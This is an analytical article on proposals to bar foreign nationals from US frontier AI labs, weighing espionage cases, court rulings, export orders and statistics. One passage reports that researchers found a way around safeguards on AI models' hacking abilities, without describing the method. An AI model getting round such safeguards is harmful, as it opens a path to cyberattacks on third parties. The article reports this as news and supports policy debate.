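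The courts have decided the dispute on other grounds. On 27 August the California court set aside one of the two designations because the statute behind it requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a more broadly worded law. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as the statute uses the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter.

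According to the law firms' descriptions, neither ruling depends on who works at Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that Judge Karen Henderson said at the oral argument in May that she saw no evidence of malice, despite a memo in which Michael accused the company of bad motives. The Washington designation remains in force, and by mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling. Michael's claim about Chinese staff is still an assertion by one party to a lawsuit.

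### The June export order

The Commerce Department went further on 12 June. In a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for all its customers. It also cut off its foreign staff's access to the models.

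According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. It was not a response to a suspected spy, and officials had not accused any of the foreign staff. The staff lost access because export law treats a release to a foreign colleague as an export.

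The restriction was also poorly matched to the concern about espionage. If the letter used "foreign person" in its usual export-law sense, a Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept working with the models, while a British colleague on a work visa could not.

The order's legal basis was also novel. The department relied partly on a rule against diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The firm adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the underlying technology or source code was not transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

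On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Restoring the foreign employees' access to one model before lifting the other controls would have been odd if officials had thought those employees were the main danger.

Just Security cites a report in The Information that government officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Industry objections reportedly kept the idea out of the June executive order on AI. This account is second-hand, and no such rule appears to have followed, but the idea has support. Mint reports that several Trump administration officials see Chinese nationals' employment at AI and technology companies as a national security vulnerability, and allege that some of these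 employees share secrets with Beijing.

### The arrest at OpenAI

On 30 September OpenAI's security team found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company used its own AI to help identify who had put it there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). On 9 October federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer with a green card who had joined the company in July 2025.

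Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

The early court filings nevertheless suggested a link to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors cited his contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to hire him, as well as his travel plans. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that the FBI arrested him three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors also said that the Saudi government had first paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that a Saudi military officer later rebooked them. His lawyer replied that the officer was his wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*,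 a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

The national security case has since weakened. In mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse granted him bail on a $1 million bond. Tse saw "no spy story" in the case at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

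At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might have had such material for legitimate reasons, and his lawyer expects most of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

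OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, an insider recorded confidential meetings, which is serious regardless of his nationality. The case would be an argument about foreign staff only if there were evidence that a foreign government was involved.

### Chinese law and relatives in China

The argument in Michael's declaration begins with Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Chinese law therefore doesn't allow a Chinese engineer in San Francisco to refuse if an intelligence officer asks her to copy a file.

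But she lives in California, where copying the file is a crime and the Chinese police can't arrest her for saying no. Intelligence services also pressured people abroad long before 2017 and don't need a law to do it. The request has force because the officer can harm her or people she cares about, such as by threatening her father's pension, questioning her sister, or refusing to renew her passport.

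This leverage only partly follows citizenship. The law on citizens' duties should no longer apply to the engineer who naturalised from China, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality, but officers can visit his parents in Chengdu as easily as before. A Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Toronto is still subject to the law, but officers have much less to threaten her with. A lab that excluded foreign nationals would dismiss her and keep the engineer, even though officers have more leverage over him.

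Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that citizenship, though a crude indicator of exposure to Chinese pressure, is something a lab can check in a minute, whereas it may never learn how vulnerable an engineer's family in Chengdu is. This argument would be somewhat weaker if the government provided the vetting help it offered in June.

The argument from Chinese law supports, at most, limits on citizens of China and of a few other countries whose governments treat their nationals abroad in the same way. That is a narrower rule than the argument's advocates sometimes suggest, since Chinese law gives a lab no reason to turn away a Canadian or an Indian.

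### What the known cases show

The strongest single example in favour of restriction is Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. He began copying confidential files in May 2022. In an application to a Chinese talent programme, he wrote that his company's product would help China build computing infrastructure on a par with the best in the world. The U.S. Department of Justice charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

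Ding's case shows that the threat is real. He took thousands of pages of files describing the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. The case is weaker evidence that foreign governments coerce employees by threatening their relatives. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. Ding was building a start-up in China, so ambition alone would explain what he did.

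His method also exposed weak controls. According to the original 2024 indictment, he spent about a year pasting material into a notes application on his work laptop, converting it to PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work. Google could have caught much of this by monitoring what left its laptops and comparing badge records with travel records, and those checks would have worked equally well for American employees.

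There may be more such cases. In *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three engineers. Prosecutors allege that they took secrets from Google and other companies and moved data to places including Iran.

Opponents of restriction can list Americans who did similar things:

- **Chenguang Gong**, a citizen of both the United States and China, copied more than 3,600 files from a defence contractor in 2023, including designs for sensors that detect missile launches. He had applied to Chinese talent programmes several times since 2014. A court sentenced him to 46 months in prison, BNO News' *Dual U.S.–China citizen sentenced for stealing missile-detection trade secrets* (2025) reports.
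- **Ahmad Abouammo**, a US citizen who worked at Twitter, passed private information about critics of the Saudi government to Saudi Arabia for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in 2022.
- **Asif Rahman**, a CIA analyst born in California, had access to top-secret information. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 to charges over leaked documents about a planned Israeli attack on Iran, according to Los Angeles Times' *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty to leaking information on planned Israeli attack* (2025).

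Rahman leaked documents that ended up on a messaging app, and the report of his plea doesn't describe him as a foreign government's spy. His case shows that a clearance can't guarantee anyone's conduct, but a lab can learn little from it about Chinese recruitment. Gong's case is the most useful. A rule against foreign nationals would have let him in, but an employer might have stopped him by asking about his applications to talent programmes, if he had answered honestly or an investigator had checked.

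A foreign intelligence service can also target a company's executives. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for one of Nvidia's major customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged an affair with her, resigned in November and returned to the job 11 days later. It doesn't establish that she obtained technical secrets from him. But if the officials are right about her, she reached Nvidia through its chief executive and a customer, and Nvidia couldn't have prevented that by changing whom it hires as engineers.

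Supporters of restriction can cite Ding and opponents can cite Gong, but none of these examples shows how common each type of case is. The dispute is about rates, so resolving it requires counting the cases of each type.

### What do the espionage figures show?

The broadest count seems at first to favour the restrictionists. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes on US soil from 1990 to 2019. He classed 890 (60%) as foreign-born, 583 as born in the United States and 12 as unknown. Immigrants never made up more than about 14% of the population in those years, so their share of the offenders was several times their share of the population. Cato usually argues for more immigration, so the finding is hard to dismiss as politically motivated.

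However, Nowrasteh counts by birthplace, so his 890 include naturalised Americans. The figure therefore overstates how many of these people a bar on foreign nationals would have excluded.

Studies that count only Americans have the opposite defect. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), written for the Defense Department, covers 209 people from 1947 to 2015. It shows that citizens spied throughout, many of them after passing an investigation. But it leaves out foreign nationals almost by definition. Most of the secrets in such cases also belonged to the government, which rarely gives foreigners access to them, so citizens would dominate any list of people who stole them.

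Both kinds of count include only people investigators caught, and investigators find more where they look harder. Andrew Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018) examined cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015, inferring each defendant's heritage from their name. The Chinese share of defendants roughly tripled after 2009, to about half. Chinese theft may have increased, the government may have shifted its attention, or both. Kim also found that prosecutors failed to prove espionage or another serious crime against about one in five of the Chinese defendants, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. One would expect this difference if investigators were acting on weaker evidence against the Chinese defendants.

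The bias could also be in the opposite direction. A well-trained agent is less likely to get caught than an engineer who uploads files to his own account, so the agents foreign governments placed most carefully may be missing from every dataset.

Even a perfect national count would mislead a lab that applied it directly, because immigrants make up a much larger share of AI researchers than of the country. Most people caught stealing AI secrets would probably be immigrants even if birthplace made no difference. To measure whether it does, an analyst would need to compare the number of thieves in each group with the number of people in that group who had the same access, and no lab publishes either number.

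Nowrasteh's count and what is known about Chinese recruitment make it reasonable to believe that employees with close ties to China pose a higher average risk than those without. The figures can't show whether the risk at a lab is two or ten times as high, but in either case nearly everyone in the group is innocent.

### Limiting hiring or limiting access

Critics of a bar on foreign nationals say that labs should control access to the models directly. To compare the two approaches using invented numbers, suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, half of them foreign nationals, and all of them can access the weights. Each citizen has a one-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and each foreign national is six times as likely to steal them.

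| Policy | People who can reach the weights | Expected thefts a year | Average time between thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 years |
| Replace all 1,000 foreign nationals with citizens | 2,000 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Keep everyone, but let only 50 people reach the weights, half of them foreign | 50 | 0.0175 | 57 years |
| Let only 50 people reach the weights, all of them citizens | 50 | 0.005 | 200 years |

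Limiting access reduces the risk far more than the hiring ban does, and nobody loses a job. It also reduces the risk from citizens, who account for all the risk that remains after a ban. Even if foreign nationals were twenty times as likely as citizens to steal, limiting access would still leave a smaller risk than the ban.

But the last row supports a modest restriction. Once only 50 people can access the weights, reserving those posts for citizens would remove more than two-thirds of the remaining risk and affect just 25 people. The lab would have to consider whether those 25 include the engineers who understand the system best, because losing them could make an outside attack easier. It would also have to consider whether a recruiter who knew that only 50 people had access would concentrate on them.

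The table assumes that the access limit works, but someone got a recorder into OpenAI's restricted conference room. It also assumes that only weights are worth stealing, although Ding took documents about training infrastructure. Much of a lab's advantage lies in training methods that hundreds of researchers know, and no lab can confine those to 50 people without slowing its own research. The case for restricting hiring is stronger for this know-how than for weights, but American researchers also spread know-how when they change jobs. OpenAI has been in litigation with Apple over claims that departing employees took confidential files to their new employers, and xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI.

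### Would the talent go to rivals?

A lab that excluded foreign nationals could lose half its research team. Just Security argues that exclusion would push top researchers towards competitors abroad, chiefly in China, which recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has courted researchers with no Chinese ties. The United States would lose their work, possibly to a rival.

The usual historical example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. American officials accused him of communist sympathies in 1950 and took away his clearance. He left for China in 1955 and later led the country's missile programme. His case shows how much harm a single mistake can do, but the case of one exceptional scientist can't show what thousands of engineers would do.

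Sheehan and Zhuang found a high stay rate among Chinese researchers, which gives the argument some support. Most of these researchers evidently prefer to stay when they can, so a ban would drive out people who weren't planning to leave.

Nobody knows how many of the researchers who lost their jobs would go to China. Someone dismissed from Anthropic might join a university, a smaller American company or a lab in London. A British researcher might go home, and the lab would lose her skills without China benefiting. Dismissing Chinese citizens would do the most harm, because Chinese companies want their knowledge and American immigration law gives them little time to find another job.

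Supporters of restriction reply that some Chinese researchers will eventually go home, and that every extra year at a frontier lab increases what they take with them. This is a reasonable argument for turning away new recruits, who have not yet learned the lab's methods, but a poor one for dismissing people who already know them, since they would leave with that knowledge immediately. Restricting only future hires, or only the most sensitive posts, would avoid the worst of this problem.

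### The Energy Department's laboratories

The US government has faced the same choice at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which have long relied on foreign scientists. In fiscal year 2023, the labs gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, according to figures cited by the Senate Intelligence Committee.

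Congress then tightened the rules for the most sensitive sites. Since April 2025, a provision in the annual defence law has generally barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of nuclear weapons plants and the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The department can grant waivers. It still reviews most foreign visitors to the other laboratories individually.

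Since 2019 the department has also forbidden its employees and its contractors' staff, including Americans, to take part in talent programmes run by the same four governments. This older rule would cover someone with Gong's history even if he had only an American passport, whereas the nationality rule would not.

There is some evidence that the laboratories had a real problem. Strider Technologies, a company that sells intelligence on economic espionage, reported in 2022 that more than 150 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021 had returned to China to support research there, some of it on military technology. Strider profits from fear of espionage, but it used public records that others can check. Its report mostly describes people who changed jobs legally, which access logs can't prevent.

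Suspicion of foreign-born staff has also threatened to drive away Americans whom the weapons laboratories could have cleared. In December 1999 the government arrested Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist and US citizen born in Taiwan, and held him in solitary confinement for nine months on 59 charges. He pleaded guilty to one, and the judge apologised for his treatment. The case led Asian American academic groups to call for a boycott of jobs at the laboratories.

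No public study appears to measure whether the 2025 ban has prevented any thefts or how much research it has hindered. A similar ban would probably disrupt more research at a frontier lab, because frontier labs rely heavily on foreign researchers. Most work at the weapons laboratories already requires a clearance, so their core staff were American before Congress acted.

A frontier lab could adopt the talent-programme rule on its own, since the rule would apply to every employee regardless of nationality. It could probably copy the ban only if a law or government contract required it to, because private employers face limits on requiring citizenship.
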